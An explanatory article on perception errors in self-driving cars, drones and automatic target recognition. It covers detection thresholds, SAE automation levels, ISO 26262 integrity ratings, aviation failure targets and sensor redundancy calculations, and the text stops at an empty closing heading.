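# Vision systems in self-driving cars and drones: why errors are so costly and human override cannot be relied on

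## What these vision systems do and what counts as an error

Self-driving cars, autonomous drones and some guided weapons rely on a perception system, which is the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar (laser ranging), radar or infrared data into a list of objects, positions and motions. The rest of the machine works from that list, so if the list is wrong, the machine steers, brakes or fires on wrong information, often before a person could have checked it. This is the basis for the claim that such machines cannot tolerate errors and that humans cannot be relied on to correct them. How far the claim holds depends on what kinds of error a perception system makes and who has to act when it makes one.

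### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

The engineering body SAE International sets out a widely used vocabulary for automated driving in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The driving subtasks it lists include steering and controlling speed, as well as detecting, recognising and classifying objects, responding to them, and planning manoeuvres. Software designers divide the same work into slightly different stages, which the example of a single pedestrian can illustrate.

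Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, and a woman is walking towards its path 35 metres ahead. The camera records pixels, the lidar produces a cloud of distance points, and the radar picks up echoes that also reveal the speed of whatever reflected them. Detection software identifies part of this data as an object, usually by drawing a box around it, and attaches a confidence score. Classification adds the label "pedestrian", which matters because a pedestrian, unlike a signpost, can move into the car's path. Tracking then links the box in the current frame to those in earlier frames, so that the system treats them as one moving person and can calculate her speed from her change in position.

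After perception, prediction software extends the pedestrian's path forward. She is 3 metres from the car's path and walking at 1.5 metres a second, so she will reach it in 2 seconds. The car will get to the same point in 2.5 seconds. Planning software compares the two times and signals the car to brake.

If the tracker instead estimates her speed at 1 metre a second, she would need 3 seconds, by which time the car would have just gone past, so the planner does not brake. The car hits her even though the system detected and labelled her correctly and the planner responded as designed to the numbers it received. The tracker can correct its estimate in later frames, but with each frame the car has less distance left in which to stop.

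### Automatic target recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the machine detection and classification of military targets in sensor data, with or without a human checking the result. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea to soldiers overloaded with sensor data. Thermal imagers and other new sensors let troops see at night and through bad weather, but the data arrived faster than a person under threat could sort it. According to the paper, the US Army had evaluated more than 75 ATR implementations since the early 1980s. The early ones picked out objects by their contrast with the background, traced their edges, and compared a few of their measurements, such as the ratio of height to length, with those of known targets. Designers chose which measurements to use by intuition. Detection did not exceed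 70 per cent even in uncluttered scenes, and recognition was little better than guessing.

Those results are dated, as designers have since turned to neural networks that learn their own features from labelled images. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) described convolutional networks, one family of these, as the most popular approach in current ATR.

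The sequence of tasks has changed less than the methods. Take a drone whose infrared camera passes over a T-72 tank. In the generic scheme that Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, laid out, software first removes noise and steadies the image. It then flags regions that stand out from the background, which is detection. From each region it extracts features and assigns narrower and narrower labels:

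- classification: a tracked vehicle, not a wheeled one
- recognition: a tank, not a truck
- identification: a T-72, not an American M1.

Some programmes add "fingerprinting", which singles out one particular vehicle, such as the car whose occupants planted a bomb.

Identifying an object takes a more detailed image than detecting it, so a sensor can show that something is there from much farther away than it can show what it is. In the late 1950s, John Johnson found that human viewers could detect an object if the image resolved one pair of light and dark lines across its narrowest dimension, but needed four pairs to recognise it and eight to identify it. With the same optics and perfectly clear air, an object that a viewer can just detect at 8 kilometres must therefore be within about 1 kilometre before the viewer can identify it.

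The meanings of the level names can also vary. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, cites a programme in which "identifying" a person on foot meant deciding whether he carried a large weapon or something like lumber or a farm tool. A claim that a system identifies targets is therefore hard to interpret without the list of labels it had to choose from.

In aided recognition, the software cues a human, who confirms the target and decides what to do. In unaided recognition, the software acts without human confirmation. The standard example is a fire-and-forget missile that locks on after launch. It selects a target, tracks it and picks the aim point, and a human may never see the image. In 1997, Ratches and his co-authors considered acceptable autonomous operation still out of reach, and in 2011 Ratches judged automatic target recognition reliable enough for only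 a few military situations.

The human check in aided recognition is more limited than the term suggests. The person and the software often look at different data. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the recogniser receives images with some 16,000 grey levels 120 times a second, while the human sees 256 levels at 30 frames a second, with annotations drawn on top. Ratches also saw ATR as a way to save radio bandwidth, since a drone could send its operator only the targets it had found instead of the whole scene. An operator with such a feed can reject a wrong cue but cannot notice an object that the software missed, because it never appears on the screen.

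### Kinds of error

A miss is a real object that the system fails to report. A false alarm is a reported object that is not there or is not of the reported kind. A wrong class is usually both. For example, a system that reports a pedestrian as a signpost has missed a pedestrian and raised a false alarm for a signpost. Engineers count these mix-ups in a confusion matrix, a table that compares each object's actual class with the class the system reported.

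Position errors are harder to count, because someone has to decide how large an error must be to count. One common rule, which Karlson and colleagues used, compares the box drawn by the detector with the box drawn by a human annotator. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts the detection only if the result reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if the detector's box is the right size but half a width too far to the left, the shared area is half a box and the total is one and a half, so the score is one third. With a threshold of one half, the detection counts as a false alarm and the real object as a miss. If the boxes only have to touch, the same output counts as a success. Video is also ambiguous, because a rock that triggers a false detection for one second can count as one false alarm or, if each frame is counted separately, as thirty. Error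 rates from two developers are therefore comparable only if both used the same scoring rules on the same data.

Position errors matter in their own right once a machine acts on the reported position. Karlson and colleagues fed the output of a neural-network detector to a simulated gun turret and measured how far the centre of each reported box lay from the true centre. The detector contributed significantly to the total aiming error. Because the targets were stationary and the test was simulated, the results can't be used as a hit rate for the field. In any setting, though, the same aiming error produces a larger miss at longer range. An error of one thousandth of a radian is half a metre at 500 metres and 3 metres at 3,000.

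### Why no threshold is safe

A detector gives each candidate a score, and the designer sets a threshold above which the system reports an object. The invented counts below show what happens when the designer moves the threshold. The test set has 1,000 image patches, 100 of which contain a pedestrian.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Misses | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
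| 0.9 (strict) | 80 | 20 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 27 | 78% |
| 0.1 (lenient) | 99 | 1 | 180 | 35% |

Going from a strict threshold to a lenient one cuts the misses from 20 to 1 but raises the false alarms from 2 to 180. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reducing both kinds of error takes a better detector, better sensors or an easier scene. A detection rate quoted alone is of little use because, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, a system that declared a target at every pixel would score 100 per cent.

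The table also makes the detector look better than it would in real scenes, which contain far more empty patches than pedestrians. With 90,000 empty patches instead of 900, the middle threshold would produce 2,700 false alarms and 95 correct reports. A threshold that worked on the test set may also have different error rates on new data.

The settings at both ends of the table are dangerous. At the strict end, the car fails to report one pedestrian in five, and a miss can kill. At the lenient end, it brakes hard for shadows and plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it. In a weapon, the more obvious danger is a false alarm that leads to a strike on a bus or a tractor, but a miss can leave an attacker free to fire. Most of the ATR algorithms that Ratches knew of in 2011 set the threshold to give a tolerable number of false alarms, without a separate limit on misses. A designer can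 ease the trade-off by having the system wait until an object shows up in several frames before it acts, but a car or a missile may not have time to wait.

### Who must act when the machine fails

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. They are easier to understand in terms of who is responsible for the driving, though people often read them as a ranking of how clever the system is.

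| Level | What the machine does while engaged | Who must act when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed control | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Steering and speed control | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | All the driving, within its operating domain | A person who stays ready to take over |
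| 4 | All the driving, within its operating domain | The machine |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a human driver could manage | The machine |

The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds or airspace for which the designers built the system. It can be very small. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, by daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Leaving the domain calls for a response, as a broken sensor does, because the designers don't guarantee how the system will behave outside it.

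When a Level 3 system meets something it cannot handle, it asks the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. Some Level 3 systems can also stop by themselves, for example where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this everywhere. A Level 4 system must handle these situations without human help. It may delay handing over control when a passenger asks for it, and its designers may rule out human takeover altogether if they think it would raise the risk of a crash.

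SAE's levels describe how roles are divided. A driver who ignores the road while the car controls its own speed still has the role of driver. A system's level therefore establishes whose job it is to act, but not whether that person is able to do it.

Carmakers have recently grown wary of Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same in two of its models. It cites high cost, weak demand, narrow operating domains and liability, which it says falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards, though SAE treats the levels as technical, not legal. Hands-free Level 2 systems, where the driver remains responsible at all times, are spreading faster. A guide in the newspaper Kommersant, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, lists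 driverless taxis at Level 4 and no system at Level 5 as of early 2026.

### Safe stops and distant helpers

When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it makes a safe stop, reaching the stable, lower-risk state that SAE and many regulations call the minimal risk condition. The car may pull onto the shoulder, drive back to a depot or simply halt in its lane. Some risk remains, since a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard. The official wording is still changing. A drafting proposal of May 2026 for the UN rules on automated driving, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Aircraft have fewer options. A fixed-wing drone cannot halt in mid-air, so it has to circle, fly home or land.

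Driverless cars often have people watching from a distance who are not driving them. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or answers while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. SAE's example is a car that stops for an object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or pilots directly, and can overrule the machine. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance to exclude driving, acting as the fallback when something fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. By this definition, a remote assistant's job is to get a stuck car moving, not to prevent a crash. But an assistant who mistakes a solid object for a bag can still send the car into it. In August, the industry consortium AVSC (2026) published guidance on how to train and assess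 these assistants.

With drones and weapons, the human is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. Usage varies, but roughly, a human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and acts without anyone able to approve or stop it. Aided recognition keeps a human in the loop, while a fire-and-forget missile has no human in the loop once launched. One drone can combine arrangements, for instance by flying itself while a person approves each shot.

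The difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is clearest when the human does nothing, whether from distraction or because of link loss, the loss of the radio connection between the drone and its operator. A drone with a human in the loop then holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack unless its designers have programmed it to break off when the link fails.

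People who accept all these definitions still disagree about how to make such machines safe. Some think developers must show that errors are rare before they release a system. Others think a system may make errors as long as it keeps them from causing harm, and that it should be judged by its record of harm. The rest think a human must always be able to intervene.

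## The view that errors must be shown to be rare before release

On the strict view, a developer must show that dangerous errors are rare enough before it lets a machine drive, fly or fire without supervision. Until then, someone able to correct the machine must supervise it. Much of the method for showing this rarity comes from civil aviation. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known advocate of this view for cars.

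The argument starts from the fact that a software update after a fatal crash can protect other people but cannot undo the death. When Waymo robotaxis kept driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that regulators should not wait for a robotaxi to kill a child before they act.

Many of the people at risk, such as pedestrians, also never agreed to it, whereas passengers choose to get into a robotaxi. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The perception system had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian and predicting where she would be. A blog post, *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, treats such defects as normal in a prototype, since the point of testing is to find them, and emphasises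 the role of the human safety driver, whose job was to catch them. The post argues that it would be unreasonable to expect people to be ready to jump clear of a test vehicle whenever they leave home.

In an ordinary car, the driver makes up for whatever the designers left out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists some of what this involves: coping with objects nobody planned for, staying out of conditions the car cannot handle, making room for fire engines, and obeying the law. Once the safety driver is gone, the machine has to do all of this, and no one is ready to correct its mistakes. The paper cites a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person underneath it and pulled over, dragging the victim.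 A human driver who had just hit someone would have had an obvious reason to get out and check. General Motors, which owned Cruise, ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman wants evidence, gathered by accepted engineering methods, that the remaining risk is acceptable. He says driverless cars need not have a crash rate of zero.

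### How removing the driver raises the grade

Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House subcommittee that following the industry's own standards was the only viable way to get safety. The central one for car electronics is ISO 26262. Engineers who use it take each hazard that a malfunction could cause and rate it on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
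- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The combination gives an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously the developer must build the function and how rarely it may fail. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that normal quality control is enough. The rows below come from the full table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).

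| Severity and exposure | C1: simple to control | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |

The result in the table depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

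Suppose a fault makes a car speed up by itself in town traffic. It could kill someone, so the severity is S3, and the car is in town traffic on most trips, so the exposure is E4. If almost any driver could stop the car by braking, the hazard is rated C1 and the level is B. If braking in time is harder but drivers normally manage it, the level is C. If there is no driver, nobody in the car can brake, and the level is D. The same fault occurs just as often in each case, and the level rises from B to D only because a person is no longer there to avert the harm. For a hazard rated S2 and E3, losing the driver turns a function that needed no special safety work into one that needs level B.

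Abbaspour and his co-authors, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, expect more automation to push some systems up the scale in this way. Koopman and Widen are more cautious and call rating controllability in a car without a crew "potentially problematic". The slides for Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* leave open which controllability value engineers should assign for full autonomy. C3 is the natural answer, because any lower rating would rely on people outside the car to save themselves, which the argument from Tempe rules out.

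A low grade can also depend on a driver who is present but no longer paying much attention. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off Level 2 feature that should engage only on suitable roads, such as motorways with clear lane markings. If the perception system wrongly judges a road suitable, the feature engages and the driver lets go of the wheel just when the car needs steering. Under ISO 26262 they graded this hazard QM, because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for the car. But when they analysed the feature for hazards that arise without a malfunction, which a companion standard covers, they found it could cause severe injuries.

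### One failure in a billion hours

For a level D function, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million operating hours. A single car would have to run day and night for more than 11,000 years to accumulate that many hours. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, would take about 27 years.

Aviation uses a similar scale, on which the permitted failure rate falls as the consequences get worse. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a limit of one per thousand flight hours for a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, and one per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner. Koopman and Wagner (2014), in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, apply that order of magnitude to autonomous vehicles in general, suggesting "perhaps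 one critical failure per billion operating hours". At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would have one critical failure about every 270 years.

Human drivers fall far short of this. Koopman puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at an average of 30 miles per hour there is one death for every 2.7 million hours of driving. The comparison is loose, because the death rate includes crashes from every cause, while each engineering target applies to one kind of failure. A car has many parts whose failure could cause a death, so each part must fail far less often than the car as a whole is allowed to crash.

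The hardware target is also incomplete because it limits only how often a chip or sensor may break. A perception system can report a pedestrian as a signpost even when every chip and sensor works perfectly.

### Why wrong images are not accidents

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the perception system reads 99.9 per cent of them correctly, it gets 36 wrong every hour. To make no more than one error in 100 million hours, it could misread only one image in 3.6 trillion.

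Not all of these 36 wrong images would lead to an accident. Some errors involve objects that do not affect the car, such as a parked van behind a fence. For much of the hour, the car's path may be empty. A single wrong image among correct ones also does little harm, because tracking software can estimate a pedestrian's position during a gap of a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

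The percentage can also make a system look safer than it is, because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the 36 errors are scattered over the hour, the car may drive normally. If they come in a row and all concern the same pedestrian, the score is still 99.9 per cent, but the system misses that person for 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres. To estimate accidents from the error rate, engineers need to know how often something is in the way, how the misses cluster, and how many can occur before it is too late to brake.

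### From a safety target to a detector

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this calculation in reverse, starting with a safety target for an aircraft and working out how good its image classifier has to be. His example, adapted from a 2024 case study by other engineers, is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for "no entry" signs, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The full design can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning.

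The first step is to assess how severe a failure would be. The pilots are already looking out for the signs, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. A missing warning therefore counts as minor, which allows one failure per thousand flight hours.

The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into its possible causes. Engineers use it to divide the event's permitted probability among those causes. Here the top event is a malfunctioning warning, and the causes include faults in the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures, and a sign detector that fails to confirm a sign. Pai takes the detector's limit of 4 failures in 10,000 flights from the earlier case study. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so he halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

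Including a neural network in a fault tree needs some justification, because fault trees conventionally include only hardware. A chip fails at random, but a trained network always gives the same answer for the same image. Pai therefore treats the images as the source of randomness. If the network misreads a tenth of the images that aircraft will encounter, its probability of failure is one in ten. This figure is valid only as long as aircraft keep encountering the same mix of scenes.

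The number of images depends on the time available for detection. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres a second, and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, which uses up 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design allows for 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.

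If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and each image is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign altogether:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The formula gives these results:

| Misses per image | Signs missed altogether |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | about 4 in 1,000 |
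| 12.4% | 2 in 10,000 (the target) |
| 1 in 10 | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 50 | just under 1 in a billion |

Pai sets the requirement at one miss in ten images, which leaves some margin. A network that finds the sign in 90 per cent of images is thus good enough for a system that may miss only 0.02 per cent of signs. A raw accuracy figure is little help in judging safety until someone has worked out how the rest of the system handles the errors.

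The last row of the table implies that a network with 98 per cent accuracy per image could reach aviation's strictest figure. This is doubtful, because the result depends mostly on the assumption that misses in different images are independent. The 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same angle within 1.2 seconds, so if low sun or a dirty lens hides it in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network finds a given sign in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 1 in 10 per image then means that the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target.

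Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that developers must test the finished system on real image sequences, where errors do cluster. The system must then meet the target for whole signs as well as the one for single images. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part to testing. The example is also an easy one. It leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the current requirements too optimistic, and it assumes a working camera and, most importantly, a pilot who is already looking out of the window. If the machine had to brake by itself with nobody watching, a missed sign would be more serious and the target would be stricter.

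### Why the rules for aircraft software fit badly

Aviation software is normally not assigned a failure rate, and Pai explains that DO-178C, the main guideline for such software, deliberately avoids the concept. Ordinary code does not wear out, so a mistake is either in the program or not. DO-178C therefore regulates how developers write and check the code, with stricter checks where a failure could have worse consequences.

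Much of this depends on tracing, in which developers break a requirement for the aircraft into smaller and smaller requirements for the software, and link each of these to the code that fulfils it and to a test. For example, if the software must give a warning whenever the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the altitude with a limit and those that check the position of the wheels. Reviewers can also spot code that serves no requirement and requirements that have no code.

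In a neural network, a requirement such as "report every pedestrian within 50 metres" cannot be traced to any line of code. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could detect tanks if the numbers were different. The network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights, which the training process adjusts to fit example images. Koopman and Wagner describe the requirements in their slides as "implicit in training data". DO-178C also has developers check that their tests have run all the code, but in many networks processing a single image runs nearly all of it, so passing this check reveals almost nothing.

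Koopman and Widen give an example of what such a review would miss. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the network may not recognise a road worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The fault is in the choice of images, so a reviewer would find no mistake in the code. Perhaps nobody thought to write a requirement about yellow clothing either.

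Engineers also have no theory for deciding what to check instead. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week-long seminar that Koopman helped to organise, with specialists from aviation, carmaking and machine learning. Engineers base their tests on knowledge of how hardware breaks and how the logic of a program goes wrong, but the participants found no comparable understanding of learned models. They concluded that this limits such models, for now, to functions whose failure people are willing to accept, and recommended using these less critical functions, of which Pai's cockpit warning is an example, to gain experience.

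Some advocates of strict proof would allow learned software in critical functions if conventional software surrounds it. An article in Scientific American argues that driverless cars need explicit safety rules as well as machine learning. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposed separating the most complex functions from simpler safety functions, which developers could then build with established methods.

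### Narrow the domain or do not deploy

One objection is that no image classifier can meet such standards, so insisting on them amounts to a ban. Supporters of the strict view reply that a developer who cannot prove a system safe for every road can try to prove it safe for a few. If that fails too, they say, the system should not go into service without human supervision.

Under ISO 26262, a smaller operating domain can lower a hazard's rating. Without a driver, controllability stays at C3, but designers can still reduce severity and exposure. A shuttle that moves at walking pace on a fenced factory road might cause only light injuries (S1), and its exposure might be E2 if it seldom meets pedestrians. The hazard would then rate QM even with nobody on board.

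Waymo's school bus violations show what narrowing the domain would mean for a large commercial service. The violations were found mainly in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that it could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used online tracking software to avoid the buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but this did not fully solve the problem, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, opened an investigation. Waymo has said that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses from the start. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. No child had been hurt when he wrote, and neither claim is firm enough to settle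 the matter. On the strict view, this uncertainty is itself a reason to keep the cars away from school buses until Waymo has shown that its fix works.

A smaller domain helps only if the vehicle stays inside it. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has reached its limits. Koopman and Widen consider detecting this harder than making a safe stop afterwards. Designers can at least prepare for sudden heavy rain on a day with a sunny forecast. It is harder to prepare for things that were missing from the training data. A perception system may classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic, and the car then drives through it without any sign that it has left its domain.

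There may also be too many rare hazards to deal with one by one. Koopman and Widen call the distribution of these hazards heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of the risk may come from a great many situations, each very unusual. Suppose there are 10,000 such situations, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. It will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. If the developer finds and fixes 1,000 of them, the interval grows only to about 11,000 miles. This makes proof before release more important, but also much harder to supply. Koopman and Widen accept that any system on the road will still have some gaps, and want developers to keep monitoring and correcting it throughout its life.

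Safety specialists disagree about when a company may remove the safety driver. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a practice in which a company drives a certain distance with safety drivers, assumes from the results that the cars will stay safe, and then continues without the drivers to gather more evidence. Some participants in the seminar argued that a company could not sell a driverless car without first showing that it works without a driver. Others saw this as marketing and said that a safety driver should stay in the car while the company is still building confidence in it.

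The strongest challenge to the strict view is that delaying release can also lead to deaths. In a comment below Koopman's article on the school buses, a reader asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. Koopman answers with a thought experiment in his essay on what is safe enough. In it, driverless cars replace all others and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doubts that the public would accept this, although 30,000 fewer people would die each year. He therefore treats a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers as one of several conditions, which also include obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

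The example shows that a lower total can hide an unacceptable pattern. But Koopman chose an extreme case and says he does not expect it to happen. His example does not settle what to do about a car that causes fewer deaths overall than human drivers but does somewhat worse around school buses. If that car were kept off the road, people would also die in ordinary crashes that it would have avoided.

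## The view that a system may absorb errors and be judged by the harm it causes

Many developers assume that a perception system will always make errors, however long they test it. They care whether the rest of the machine keeps those errors from hurting anyone, and whether the finished machine hurts fewer people than human drivers do. If it does, they say, holding it back leads to avoidable deaths. The most detailed accounts of how this should work come from companies with a commercial interest, especially Mobileye, which supplies camera systems to carmakers, and Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017. Waymo argues mainly from its fleet's crash record.

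### How many errors the road forgives

Engineers at Intel and Mobileye tried to work out how often a perception error ends in a crash. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count an error as relevant to safety only if it changes what the planning software does, either by triggering a needless emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. Even a relevant error does harm only in certain situations. If the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead but that vehicle is pulling away, nothing happens. The crash rate is therefore a product:

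crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of driving time in which such an error causes a crash

The engineers took the second number from drone recordings of German motorways. About 20 per cent of the time, the vehicle ahead was braking or the gap was closing fast enough for a miss to matter. Human drivers on these motorways cause one accident with severe or fatal injuries every 130,000 hours or so. To cause roughly as few, one every 100,000 hours, a driverless car can make at most one dangerous miss every 20,000 hours. To do ten times better, it can make at most one every 200,000 hours.

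So about four in five dangerous misses do not lead to a severe crash, which is far too few to make up for a poor detector. Oboril and colleagues ran an academic detector, working from lidar alone, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three dangerous misses lasting 17 frames in all. Counting every frame as a separate miss, and assuming that the missed vehicles were standing still, they calculated one severe crash every 0.4 hours. If the three misses count as three events, the figure is 2.3 hours, still more than 40,000 times worse than the target of 100,000 hours. They expected a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do much better. The rest of the improvement has to come from the system's design.

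### Waiting for several frames

The simplest safeguard is to wait for more evidence. When a detector detects a new object, the tracking software opens a provisional track and predicts where the object should appear in the next frame. A detection close to that position counts as a hit. Under a "3 of 5" rule, the tracker passes the object to the planner once it has three hits in five frames. After that, it keeps the track through short gaps in detection and deletes it only after a longer one.

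Suppose the detector misses a real object in 10 per cent of frames and reports a phantom at a given spot in 1 per cent. If errors in different frames are unrelated, the rule fails to confirm a real object within five frames about 9 times in 1,000, and confirms a phantom about once in 100,000. The rule makes both kinds of error rarer, which changing the detection threshold cannot do.

At ten frames a second, waiting for three hits delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds and can delay it by 0.4, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 to 6 metres. Errors also tend to occur together in successive frames, as in Pai's example of the taxiing aircraft, so the real gain is smaller than the calculated one. The rule works best against brief phantoms, which are less dangerous anyway. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a phantom that makes a car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h causes a severe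 rear-end crash only if the vehicle behind is following at less than 20 metres, a gap of about half a second.

### Combining sensors that fail differently

If fog hides a pedestrian in every frame from one camera, more frames from that camera will not help, but a different sensor might. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), Mobileye's account of its own method, points out that radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which seldom confuse a camera. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may report objects that aren't there because droplets reflect its light.

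If failures of two sensing channels are unrelated, the chance that both fail is the product of the separate chances. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, which is two hours of driving a day for almost 14 years. In any given hour, the chance that both fail is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or once in 100 million hours. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, uses this reasoning to argue that channels with 10,000 hours between failures can together reach a target of 10 million. Mobileye announced a design on this principle in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), with two completely separate self-driving systems in one car.

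The calculation counts two failures as joint if they fall in the same hour, but the danger on the road depends on whether they overlap. If each failure lasts one second, they overlap only about once in 180 billion hours, but if a channel can fail unnoticed and stay that way for ten hours, they overlap about once in 5 million hours. A self-test that finds a dead sensor quickly can therefore make overlaps much rarer.

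The designer must also decide what the car does when the channels disagree. The table assumes that each channel misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours and raises a dangerous false alarm just as often, and that all failures are unrelated.

| Rule for braking | Hours between misses | Hours between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two channels, either one is enough | 100 million | 5,000 |
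| Two channels, both must agree | 5,000 | 100 million |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 33 million | 33 million |

With two channels, the car gains protection against one kind of error and loses some against the other. Three channels with a majority vote reduce both, and this is the scheme that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse. They allow for some connection between failures through a factor *c*, which is 1 if two channels fail together only as often as chance predicts and higher if they do so more often. If each channel has a chance *p* of each kind of error, then

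P(dangerous miss or false alarm) ≤ 6 × c × p²

The 6 comes from three possible pairs of channels multiplied by two kinds of error. This approach appeals to developers because they can test each channel separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. Testing the whole system directly for one error in a billion hours would take as much driving as 3.3 million American cars do in a year.

However, the formula leaves little room for shared weaknesses. With *p* at one in 100,000 hours, the result stays below one in a billion only if *c*, the ratio of how often the channels fail together to how often chance predicts they would, is below about 1.7. A low sun or heavy rain that impairs several sensors at once could easily push *c* above that limit.

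### Why misses and false detections need separate targets

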